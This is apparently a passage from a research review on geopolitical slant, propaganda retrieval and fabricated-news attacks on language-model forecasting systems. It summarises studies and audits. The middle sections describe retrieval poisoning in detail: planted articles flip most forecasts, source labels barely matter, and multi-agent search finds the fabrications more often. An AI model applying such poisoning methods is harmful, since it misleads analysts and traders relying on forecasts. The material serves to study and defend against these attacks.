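*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests questions closer to those that analysts ask. In September 2026, Chupilkin had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. Ten were Russian arguments, for example that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and ten were the matching Ukrainian arguments. The score was the average agreement with the Russian statements minus the average agreement with the Ukrainian ones. A model that averaged 20 on the Russian statements and 70 on the Ukrainian ones would score −50.

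The models sided with Ukraine in every language, but by very different margins. The score was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. Support was weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.3. Chupilkin also matched languages to countries. Countries in whose languages the models gave more pro-Ukrainian answers had sent Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71). They had also voted for Ukraine more often at the United Nations, though that correlation was weaker (0.38).

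Chupilkin suggests information warfare as a possible route but says he didn't trace any narrative through training data. The Russian result doesn't fit a simple version of that explanation well, because Russian state media publish enormous amounts in Russian, yet the score in Russian is only about three points from the average across countries. Part of the pattern could also come from weaker language skills. A model that is weak in Sango may give all twenty statements middling ratings, which would produce a score near zero and look like sympathy for Russia. The translations were made and checked by machine, which adds to this doubt.

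Most of the statements are also judgements with no agreed answer, so the test measures slant. Slant can still matter for a forecast. A model whose answers place more of the blame for the war on NATO may also predict different terms for a peace settlement. But none of these studies estimated how a change in tone would affect the probabilities in a forecast.

### Estimates and territorial claims

If a model gives different death tolls for the same air strike depending on the language of the question, at least one of them is wrong. Chupilkin cites a 2025 study by Steinert and Kazenwadel, *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, which compared answers in Arabic and Hebrew, and in Turkish and Kurdish. A difference between languages could come from state media, but independent reporters writing in different languages also cover different attacks and rely on different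 casualty counts. For a forecaster, the source of the difference matters less than its effect on the forecast. A forecast of whether deaths will pass a threshold by the end of the year starts from the number of deaths so far, and an analyst who asks in only one language would not see the other figure.

Country ratings are another routine product of intelligence work. Loaiza (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom with a human benchmark and found that the models' ratings were too low, especially for the countries with the freest press. Five of the six rated their developer's home country 7% to 260% more positively than their general negative bias would predict. State control of the press doesn't obviously explain either result. The home-country bias is at least as likely to come from the developer's choices or the mix of languages in the corpus. Because of this bias, a second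 model from the same country may not correct the first one's ratings.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation and sells data about it to AI developers, tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, a difference NewsGuard attributes to the sources available in each language. This nine-point gap in factual errors is much smaller than the gaps in tone that Waight and colleagues found, though the scales aren't comparable. Because chatbots search the web, the test can't show whether the errors came from training data or search results.

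Chinese law regulates what Chinese models may say, so their developers' choices also affect the answers. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open-source AI models* describes another NewsGuard test, in which five Chinese models answered questions about Sandy Cay, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. All five gave Beijing's position and left out the Philippine one.

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on territorial disputes, in which the effect could come only from retrieval. They used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. For each question, a model had to choose which claimant a territory belongs to. Each question was posed in the languages of the countries involved, such as Russian, Ukrainian and English for Crimea. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered with no articles, with Wikipedia articles, or with articles from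 the state media archive that the team had extracted from web corpora.

The researchers varied which outlets' articles a model received. In one condition, the model received articles only from Russian outlets for a question in Russian and only from Ukrainian outlets for a question in Ukrainian. In the other, it received articles from all the claimants' outlets for every question. The researchers also compared articles that state media had written in English for foreign readers with articles in the countries' own languages.

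Models given only one side's articles shifted their answers towards that side. The team measured this by comparing how often models gave the answer Wikipedia supports in the language of the country that controls the territory and in the languages of its rivals. With one-sided English articles, Llama and Command-R, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, gave that answer more than twice as often in one case as in the other (a relative difference of over 100%). The difference was smaller with articles in the countries' own languages. Li and colleagues suggest that the English articles may be more polarising, because governments write them to persuade foreigners, or that the models may absorb a slant more readily in English.

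Mixing the claimants' articles made every model's answers more consistent between languages, but not more accurate, whether the articles came from state media or Wikipedia. Adding state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 combinations and raised it in 2, and the mixed articles did worst. Adding Wikipedia articles raised agreement in 7 of 8, but the comparison favors them because Wikipedia was also the answer key. When a model given both governments' claims departs from Wikipedia, its answer may be confused, or it may reflect the dispute over the territory.

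The first condition is the realistic danger for a forecasting system, because software that searches in the language of the question will retrieve one side's articles, even if nobody chose that, when the question is about a country where one government supplies most of the news.

### How often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims

The best-known figures on Russian propaganda in chatbots come from two audits in spring 2025, and they differ by a factor of six. Both audits tested chatbots on claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network.

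In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a NewsGuard report, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They concluded that the network was deliberately seeding chatbots with propaganda. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots supported false claims in only 5% of answers. "Grooming" is their term for publishing falsehoods so that chatbots will pick them up. They thought most of what they saw was explained by data voids, which are subjects on which a search finds little reliable text.

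| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Test material | 15 false claims from the network | 13 prompts: 5 taken from NewsGuard, 5 on obscure claims, 3 on widely debunked ones |
| Answers supporting a false claim | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |
| Citations of Pravda sites | By 7 of the 10 chatbots | In 8% of answers (34 of 416) |
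| Full set of prompts public | No | Yes |

The number of claims and the number of chatbots that cited Pravda come from The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian website that summarised the NewsGuard report.

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. NewsGuard's 2024 audit of Russian claims, which arrived at a similar figure of 31.75%, used three prompts for each claim. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, one asked neutrally for the facts, one assumed the claim was true, and one came from a "malign actor" who wanted help writing disinformation. A chatbot that obeys the last request has failed a safety test but hasn't necessarily been misled. If the 2025 audit used the same three prompts, two thirds of its answers were to prompts that pushed towards the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues object that the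 2025 audit relied on obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters.

They also accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it. The published breakdown doesn't support this for answers that debunked the claim outright. *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, published by The Decoder, reports that 33.5% of answers repeated the claim, 48.2% identified it as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive. The criticism may still apply to answers that repeated a claim with a warning, which had a separate category in the 2024 audit.

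The Harvard audit also has weaknesses. The researchers put each prompt to each chatbot eight times, four in Manchester and four in Bern, so the 416 answers cover only 13 questions. Three of the questions were about claims that major outlets had already debunked. The audit also left out the smaller chatbots that NewsGuard had included. But 5% is the better estimate for Copilot, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in April 2025, because anyone can check the audit's prompts and coding.

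### Search, training and gaps in the news

The argument that data voids explain the Pravda citations is based on which prompts produced them. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims cited the network, and the chatbots found better sources on subjects that major outlets had covered. Prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 14 citations in 160 answers, and prompts on obscure claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia, produced 20 in 160.

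*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that when NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, all except DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. They did much worse on the story of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor who supposedly died in a Russian strike in January 2025. Several repeated it, although Denmark's military denied that any such instructor existed. The name was so rare in the news that Russian reports dominated the search results.

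Whether anyone is deliberately targeting these gaps remains in dispute. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit them would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates everything its sources publish. That argument about intent is reasonable, but it makes less difference to the risk, because a network that republishes everything in dozens of languages will fill many gaps without aiming at any. The two explanations can both be true. Analysts also encounter data voids more often than ordinary users do, since intelligence questions are often about a minor commander or last week's events in a small town. The 5% average may be too low for such questions.

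Neither audit provides much evidence about training. A chatbot that cites a Pravda article found it by searching, and the Jepp Hansen story was at most a few months old when chatbots repeated it, too recent for most of them to have learned it in training. Common Crawl had saved almost nothing from the English-language Pravda site by late 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez's summary refers to chatbots' "retrieved data", but some retellings, including the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, presented the result as a finding about training.

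The absence of citations doesn't rule out an effect of training either, because a model that learned a falsehood in training has no source to cite. In the Harvard audit, only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about two thirds of those 21 answers, while almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini's errors may therefore have come from other websites, from its training data or from invention. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help to separate these causes, but neither team reports doing so.

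Later audits mostly count citations. Sadeghi reports that in May 2025 NewsGuard found some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories, citing other Russian sources instead. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 questions about the war in five languages. According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources in responses*, nearly one answer in five referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, some of them banned in the EU. Questions biased towards Russia drew more of these references than neutral ones did. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in the July Euronews article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers were still finding such citations.

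An answer can cite Pravda and still be correct. Of the 34 Harvard answers that cited Pravda, 30 did not use the link to support the false claim. But about ten of those 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified it as a source of disinformation. An analyst reading the other 29 would have had to know the network's web addresses to recognise the source.

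## Fabricated news read at the moment of forecasting

When a chatbot cites a Pravda article, its reader may recognise the source, but a forecasting system may report only a probability, drawn from dozens of articles that its user never sees. A false story can affect that probability without reaching the training data, because a system that searches the news may find an article published only a week earlier.

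Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how much fabricated articles change forecasts of real events. Both assumed an attacker who can publish articles but can't see the system's searches or change anything inside it. Lu and Zhang tested small open models using a very large news archive. Zhang and Stadie tested stronger models and rebuilt versions of two leading forecasting systems, using much smaller archives.

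### What a few false articles did to small models

Lu and Zhang had a language model write false news articles about each of their 500 resolved questions, then added them to the archive of 17.4 million real articles. They counted a forecast as flipped if it crossed 0.5 to the side the false articles supported. Only forecasts that started on the other side were eligible, so their flip rate is the same measure as the reversal rate in other studies.

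A single article in favour of "yes" flipped 56% of eligible forecasts by the standard version of the system, which ran on Qwen2.5 7B, and raised the average forecast by 13 percentage points. Three articles flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. Ten articles moved the average forecast by 27 points, only about twice as far as one.

Some of these forecasts would have flipped without the false articles. When Lu and Zhang ran the standard version twice without them, random variation flipped 12% of forecasts. They also added five neutral articles per question, which covered the subject without favouring either outcome, to measure the models' tendency to raise their forecasts after any relevant article. The neutral articles flipped 30% of eligible forecasts to "yes", while five false articles flipped 74%. The false articles' slant therefore accounts for 44 percentage points, and the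 added text on the topic accounts for much of the remaining 30.

The table shows the results with five articles per question. The calibrated version was told to consider base rates and given fewer articles. Hermes, a different model built on Llama 3.1 8B, read articles that Qwen had written.

| Forecaster | Outcome the false articles supported | Flipped by neutral articles | Flipped by false articles | Brier score, before → after |
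|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard | Yes | 30% | 74% | 0.250 → 0.451 |
| Qwen, standard | No | 17% | 62% | 0.250 → 0.217 |
| Qwen, standard | Opposite of the original forecast | 23% | 69% | 0.250 → 0.346 |
| Qwen, calibrated | Yes | 23% | 77% | 0.184 → 0.432 |
| Qwen, calibrated | No | 24% | 65% | 0.184 → 0.177 |
| Qwen, calibrated | Opposite of the original forecast | 23% | 73% | 0.184 → 0.372 |
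| Hermes | Yes | 32% | 76% | 0.226 → 0.367 |

When the false articles opposed each original forecast, the calibrated version's Brier score doubled from 0.184 to 0.372. Neutral articles alone raised it to 0.227, so nearly a quarter of the loss of accuracy came from adding relevant text of any kind.

False articles in favour of "no" slightly improved the average Brier score, although they flipped most of the eligible forecasts. The models' original forecasts were much too high on average, so pushing them down usually moved them closer to the outcome. Someone who looked only at the average score would have thought the system had improved slightly.

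The calibrated version forecast more accurately than the standard version but was no harder to flip with false articles. It kept only articles that scored at least 5 out of 6 for relevance, which removed a larger share of the real articles than of the false ones. The false articles averaged 5.8 because they were about the exact event in the question, while real articles averaged 3.4. As a result, about 3.7 of the five articles that the calibrated version could keep were false, compared with 4.1 of ten in the standard version.

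One question was whether Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would be insolvent in 2025. The market probability was 9%, and Tether did not become insolvent. The standard version's forecast rose from 15% to 95% after it read the false articles, one of which reported that Tether had filed for bankruptcy. A forecast that high would be reasonable if the report were true, so the model's mistake was to treat an unverified claim as almost certain.

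### Why the publisher's name made no difference

Lu and Zhang gave the same false articles different publisher labels. The average forecast moved by 21.5 points when the labels named major news agencies, 21.2 when they named obscure websites and 21.4 when they named the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. These differences are small, so an attacker would gain little by impersonating a major agency such as Reuters.

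The design of the pipeline may explain this. The model forecasts from summaries, and the instructions for writing them don't require the publisher's name, so it may have been lost before the model weighed the evidence. If so, the result shows that the pipeline doesn't take publishers into account, but a model that saw the name next to each claim might behave differently.

Zhang and Stadie's system showed the model a source name with each passage, and the fabricated articles had the names of news services that don't exist. The models mostly followed these articles anyway. This suggests that an unfamiliar source name doesn't stop a model from relying on an article, though the study didn't test whether a reputable name would have made the articles more persuasive.

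Another reason for caution is that Lu and Zhang's forecasters were weak even without an attack. Answering 0.15, the share of events that happened, to every question would have earned a Brier score of 0.127, better than any of their systems. Market prices scored 0.074. Lu and Zhang acknowledge that larger models may be less likely to accept fabricated news.

### Whether a stronger model follows the article

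Zhang and Stadie tested five models: GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.3 Flash. They used 183 questions about share prices, such as what a company's return would be over the next five days, and 308 questions from prediction platforms about sports, politics and economic data. For each question they chose a direction in advance and had another model write one article reporting an invented event that supported it.

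A fabricated article can change a forecast only if the system retrieves it and the model gives it weight. The researchers measured these steps separately. In one test they placed the article at the top of the passages the model read, and in another they added it to the archive and let each system search as usual.

When a model read a fabricated article that contradicted its original forecast, it reversed the forecast to match the article 82% of the time on stock questions and 74% of the time on prediction-market questions. The rates for individual models ranged from 75% to 97% on stock questions and from 73% to 77% on prediction-market questions. Models reversed 88% of political forecasts, 83% of economic ones and 51% of sports ones. These models were newer and larger than Lu and Zhang's, but they were still not resistant to fabricated news.

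Many stock forecasts are close to zero, so a small change can reverse their direction. Running the forecasts again with no article reversed 17% of them. But on 83 questions where the original forecast was large enough for a trader to act on, one fabricated article still reversed about 76% of the forecasts.

As a control, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article that the system hadn't retrieved in the same position as the fabricated one. On stock questions, where the practical decision could be up, down or too small to act on, genuine articles changed 22% of decisions and fabricated ones changed 64%. On prediction-market questions, the figures were 17% and 52%. The typical stock forecast moved by 0.2 percentage points after a genuine article and by 1.0 after a fabricated one.

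The control shows that new text accounts for only about a third of the effect, but this doesn't mean that false news influences models' forecasts more than true news would. Each fabricated article described an event chosen to influence that particular forecast, while most genuine articles contain nothing so dramatic. One fabricated article said that the US Federal Trade Commission had fined Disney $2.5 billion. After finding it, the rebuilt Grok system lowered its forecast for Disney's five-day return from +1.4% to −2.4%. A true report of such a fine should have lowered the forecast too.

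The models rarely questioned the invented events. In their written reasoning for forecasts based on a single search, they gave the event as a reason 95% of the time and expressed doubt about it 6% of the time. But when told that exactly one of the five passages was false, they identified it in 94% of cases. They can apparently tell which passage looks most suspicious, but this is of limited use because nobody knows in advance whether search results contain a fabrication.

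### How often the system finds it

The study tested five simple systems that each make one forecast from a handful of passages. Four of them found the fabricated article in 2–4% of runs. The fifth, which combined keyword matching with a search by meaning, found it in 15%. The rate also depended on what else was in the news. For the fifth system, it ranged from 7% to 29% across the four periods tested.

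Thorough searching helps the multi-agent systems forecast well, but it also led them to find the fabricated article far more often. On a common set of 60 stock questions, the rebuilt AIA Forecaster retrieved it in 88% of runs and the rebuilt Grok system in 90%, compared with 17% for the best simple system. The agents in a multi-agent system search separately, so a story that one search misses is likely to turn up in another.

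These figures count a run even if only one agent found the article. If finding the article and following it were independent, multiplying the two rates would give roughly the share of forecasts that reverse when the system searches for itself. The table compares that product with the share Zhang and Stadie measured.

| System and type of question | Found by own search | Reversed when placed in context | Product | Reversed under own search |
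|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, stocks | 88% | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| AIA Forecaster, sports | 88% | 31% | 27% | 22% |
| AIA Forecaster, politics | 98% | 63% | 62% | 63% |
| AIA Forecaster, economic data | 89% | 62% | 55% | 46% |
| Grok system, stocks | 90% | 93% | 84% | 41% |
| Grok system, sports | 85% | 33% | 28% | 26% |
| Grok system, politics | 97% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| Grok system, economic data | 83% | 69% | 57% | 57% |

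The product predicts the measured rate well for politics and sports, but it is much too high for stocks, especially in the Grok system. When the researchers placed the article themselves, every agent saw it in its first search result. When the system ran its own searches, perhaps only a few agents found the article, or found it below other articles, and the rest outvoted them. The measured rates in the last column are therefore the best estimates of how vulnerable the whole system is. Politics has the highest rates, with 63% of opposing forecasts reversed in one system and 74% in the other.

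When the simple system did its own searches, it reversed 33% of opposing stock forecasts, the same rate as the AIA Forecaster. It found the article in 17% of runs, and reversed 76% of forecasts in those runs and 20% in the rest. These figures imply an overall rate of about 30% (0.17 × 0.76 + 0.83 × 0.20), with more than half of the reversals coming from runs in which it didn't find the article. Most of the AIA Forecaster's reversals, by contrast, came from the article.

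Averaging the agents' forecasts gave only a little protection. Placing the article in context changed 60% of decisions for a simple system, 39% for a single AIA agent and 34% for the full AIA system, which averages several agents. Most of the improvement came before the averaging, because an agent reads about 22 passages and the simple system reads only five. The protection also depended on the model. With Grok 4.20, the AIA Forecaster reversed 96% of opposing forecasts, about the same as a single call to Grok.

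In 29% of attacked runs, the AIA supervisor noted in its reasoning that the story came from a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor's forecast replaces the agents' average only when the supervisor is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor overrode the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast in the direction the fabricated article supported.

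### Two articles that contradict each other

Contradictory evidence should make a forecaster more cautious. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 stock questions by adding a second fabricated article that supported the opposite direction. They counted the forecasts that were too small to act on, meaning under 0.5 percentage points for a one-day return or 1.5 points for a five-day return.

Without fabricated articles, 68% of the forecasts were too small to act on. This fell to 30% with one fabricated article and was 31% with two that disagreed. The typical forecast was almost twice as large as the original forecast. With the first fabricated article alone, 86% of forecasts went in its direction, but only 44% did when the opposing article was added. Adding the second article did not make the models more cautious, but the attacker no longer controlled the direction of their forecasts.

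In one case, a model originally forecast that Texas Instruments shares would rise by 0.6% in five days. It then read two invented reports, one of an $18.5 billion supply contract with Apple and one of a government antitrust lawsuit. It forecast a 4.0% rise when the contract report came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit report came first. Order alone rarely had such a large effect. On average, placing an article first increased how often it won out over the other by only about nine percentage points, and the content mattered more.

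The models' reasoning mentioned the contradiction in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 written explanations hedged on which way the share price would go. This is partly because each forecast had to be a single return, so a model could not report a wide range even if its reasoning pointed to a big move in an uncertain direction. The models could still have forecast a return close to zero, which is the average of two equally likely opposite moves, but they seldom did.

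The AIA Forecaster handled the conflict somewhat better, because agents that took different sides partly cancelled each other out. Even so, only 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 76% when there were no fabrications. The experiment covered only share prices, but the result is worrying for anyone forecasting a war, where each side routinely publishes reports that contradict the other's.

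### Why average accuracy hides the harm

Zhang and Stadie compared the stock forecasts with actual share price movements. The forecasts had the right direction 48% of the time before the attack and 52% of the time with a fabricated article in context, so the attack does not appear to have made them less accurate.

The invented events never happened, but share prices still moved, and sometimes they moved in the direction that the article supported. This was the case on 96 of the 183 questions. Separating those questions from the other 87 gives a very different picture:

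| Direction the article supported | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| Turned out right | 96 | 46% | 86% |
| All | 183 | 48% | 52% |

The overall figure is the average of the two groups, weighted by number of questions. After the attack it is (87 × 0.149 + 96 × 0.860) / 183 = 0.522. The large loss in one group and the large gain in the other almost cancel out.

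The same thing will happen whenever the article is right about half the time. Let q be the share of articles whose direction turns out to be right, and f the share of forecasts that follow the article. The forecast is correct if it follows a right article or goes against a wrong one, so

accuracy = q · f + (1 − q)(1 − f)

If q is 0.5, accuracy is 0.5 however often the forecaster follows the article (f). In the experiment, q was 0.52 and f was about 0.86, so the forecaster's accuracy depended on the attacker's. An attacker who picked the wrong direction every time would have cut the forecaster's accuracy to about 14%, while one with inside information could have raised it to about 86%.

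A person trading on these forecasts would mostly make the trades the attacker wanted. They couldn't discover this by splitting the results as the researchers did, because they wouldn't know which articles were false.

The harm was well hidden partly because the original forecasts were no better than a coin toss, so the attack had no skill to destroy. A forecaster that had been right 70% of the time would also have fallen to about 52%, and its operator would eventually have noticed. Most questions on prediction markets have a clear favourite, so an attacker who pushes against it will usually move the forecast away from the correct answer and worsen the average score. When Lu and Zhang pushed against each original forecast, the Brier score doubled. When they pushed towards "no", which was usually right, the damage no longer appeared in the average, just as with the stocks.

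Zhang and Stadie repeated the test on ForecastBench's own stock questions. Accuracy fell from 51% to 27% when the article's direction was wrong and rose from 59% to 88% when it was right. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 55% to 56%.

### How close the tests come to a live system

For ethical reasons, neither team published fabricated news on the open web. Zhang and Stadie's archives each held about 2,900 to 4,500 passages from two weeks of news, so a false article competed with few others. A web search engine has far more to choose from and may rank an unknown site low. But size alone offers little protection. In Lu and Zhang's archive of 17.4 million articles, the search still retrieved the false ones 84% of the time, partly because it fetched twenty articles and the false ones closely matched the questions.

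Real reporting on the same subject seems to make a fabricated article less likely to reach the model. Some of Zhang and Stadie's questions asked whether a price would be above a certain level on a certain date. The best simple system found the fabricated article for only 5% of these, because the archive held many genuine price reports that ranked above it. When the researchers put the article in the model's context, it still reversed 88% of the forecasts that had disagreed with it. Subjects with little coverage are therefore likely to be the most exposed, as they were in the audits of chatbots and Pravda.

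The archives were also frozen, so nobody could respond to the false story. If a news site reported a $2.5 billion fine against Disney, the company would deny it and reporters would call the regulator. A live system might find the denial, or search for the regulator's announcement and find none. The rebuilt AIA and Grok systems couldn't do this because they searched only the archive. The results apply to the period before a correction appears, which may last hours for a story about a large company and much longer for one about a village near a front line.

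The fabricated articles were also better suited to their purpose than most false stories in circulation. The researchers commissioned each one for a particular question, and a stock article entered the experiment only if it moved another model's forecast in the intended direction, so the 82% rate is for articles that had already shifted one model's forecast. A propaganda outlet that writes for a general audience would probably affect any single question less, but it could affect many more questions.

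The effect was weaker for forecasts further ahead. On ForecastBench's stock questions, the article reversed 72% of opposing seven-day forecasts by the simple systems but 54% of thirty-day ones. In the Grok system, the rate fell from 95% to 39%. Lu and Zhang found a similar pattern. Forecasts flipped less often on Metaculus questions (53%), which tend to have later deadlines and more detailed rules, than on Polymarket questions (72%). These results don't establish what would happen to a forecast for a year ahead. The false stories in both studies were also mostly about single events, and the effect of a long-running narrative might not fade in the same way.

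Both papers also tested defences, which reduced the effect but had costs and weaknesses of their own.

### False reports and prediction markets

People already have a financial reason to publish false reports about the events that forecasting systems are asked to predict. Zhang and Stadie cite two frauds on ordinary financial markets. In 2015, someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon, and Avon's shares rose 20%. In 2021, someone issued a fake press release announcing a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency Litecoin, and Litecoin's price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the partnership.

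In August 2026, an unknown company, Median Strategies, published polls of three American elections, then admitted that it had made them up. One showed the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, about 12 points ahead. Her campaign shared it, and a newspaper reported it. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reports that the price of a bet on Bass rose from about 63 to 65 cents within fifteen minutes on the prediction market Kalshi. About twenty accounts on its rival Polymarket bet on her at around the same time. The American Prospect found a larger rise on Polymarket, from 61 cents the day before the poll to a peak of 70 cents just before the hoax was revealed, but no clear sign that anyone had profited from it.

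The man behind the polls, a 21-year-old graduate, called them a social experiment. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi checked his account and found no bets on the races concerned, and that he doesn't appear to have an account on Polymarket. Kalshi also argued that its market had filtered out the misinformation because it "barely reacted". Kalshi has an interest in that conclusion, but the movement on its market was small. This wasn't a hard test, though, because a poll showing Bass ahead matched the market's existing odds.

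The fake Wisconsin poll was more misleading. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that it gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead over David Crowley in the Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point. The poll didn't visibly move either market. Hong was already the clear favourite, so it mostly confirmed a mistake that genuine sources had also made. The New York Times and another aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, excluded the Median polls from their databases because the company wouldn't provide basic information about itself, which a forecasting system's relevance filter doesn't check.

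Other cases involve the sources used to settle bets. By mid-November 2025, Polymarket had nearly 100 open markets on the war in Ukraine, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). In one, people bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad by the middle of the month, and Polymarket relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, to settle the bet. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened, the bet paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map.

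The Institute for the Study of War confirmed the edit in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), which calls it "unauthorized and unapproved" and says that staff removed it before work began on 16 November. The statement doesn't mention betting. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that bettors had put $1.3 million into the market, and that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website on 18 November. An unnamed source said the researcher had been fired. No public evidence shows that the person who made the edit had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had. 404 Media puts the edit about half a day before the night that the institute gives.

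A similar suspicion arose in Paris in April 2026, over a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport that Polymarket used to settle bets on the weather. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that the sensor recorded a sudden rise that no other station nearby recorded, and that a bettor made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 stake. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, say it happened twice that month. The French weather service filed a complaint about tampering, but when these reports appeared, the police hadn't established what caused the readings.

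In another case, bettors tried to change a true news report. Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, describes what happened after he reported for The Times of Israel that an Iranian missile had landed on open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the market's rules an intercepted missile didn't count. Those who had bet against a strike pressed him to write that the missile had been intercepted. They circulated a fabricated screenshot in which he seemed to agree, one offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian, and others threatened his life. He refused and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

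None of these accounts mentions a language-model forecaster that was misled, though one searching for news at the time could have found the false poll or the altered map. Cases like Myrnohrad can also corrupt forecasters' scores. A system that gave the town's capture a probability of 0.02 would have been close to the truth, but if researchers took the outcome from Polymarket, its Brier score would be 0.96 instead of 0.0004. Of the 500 questions in Lu and Zhang's study, 334 came from Polymarket. One wrong outcome among 500 would change an average score by only about 0.002, but training a model on that outcome would also push it toward the worse forecast.

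## Future information in the data and inflated forecasting scores

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test forecasting systems on the past. In a backtest, they ask a system to forecast from an earlier date and score its answer against what happened. But a search may turn up the outcome, or the model's weights may already contain it if the training data includes later news. A correct answer about the 2024 American election could then come from memory, and it would earn the same score as a real forecast.

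Leakage also distorts measurements of the harm that false data does. In the invented missile example, a false report raised the forecast of a border closure from 0.225 to 0.65. The border stayed open, so the Brier score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, a harm of 0.37. Suppose the training data also included later news that the border stayed open, and that this moves every forecast halfway to zero. The forecasts become 0.11 and 0.33, the Brier scores become 0.01 and 0.11, and the measured harm is only 0.09, a quarter of the real figure. If the false report instead completely overrides the effect of the later news, the score rises from 0.01 to 0.42, and the measured harm is 0.41, slightly more than the real figure. A researcher with a contaminated baseline may not know whether the measured harm is too high or too low.

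### How much a small leak is worth

The halfway shift is a case of a simple model that Zhang and Stadie set out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), a separate study from their work on fabricated news. Let w be the share of the distance to the outcome that leaked information moves the forecast:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) · honest forecast + w · outcome

Suppose a model's forecast is a weighted average of the leaked outcome, with weight w, and the forecast it would have made without the leak, with weight 1 − w. The leak then multiplies the error by 1 − w. Because the Brier score squares the error, the leak removes 1 − (1 − w)² of the score. That is 75% when w is 0.5 and 51% when w is 0.3, so a vague memory of the outcome is enough to make the model look much more accurate than it is. The absolute improvement is largest where the forecast without the leak would have been most wrong,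 so leakage helps most on outcomes that surprised people.

Zhang and Stadie measured the effect of leaks by planting them in training data. They further trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. One leaked document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 improved it by about 0.04, and 64 improved it by 0.063. An improvement of 0.01 is about three times the margin by which the AIA Forecaster beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. With 64 documents per question, the score improved by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

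Researchers often look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, and four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions. The older questions were closer to the cutoffs, so the models had fresher background knowledge about them, which is legitimate. Adding more questions doesn't separate this effect from leakage.

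Checking accuracy around the cutoff date does help. Accuracy based on legitimate knowledge should decline gradually, but leaked outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop there suggests a leak. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, equal to 0.078 on the Brier score, by comparing its forecasts with those that other GPT-5 models had made before the events. That estimate relies on only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff. Their other tests of current forecasters found no significant leakage, though they could have missed an inflation of 0.05 or more.

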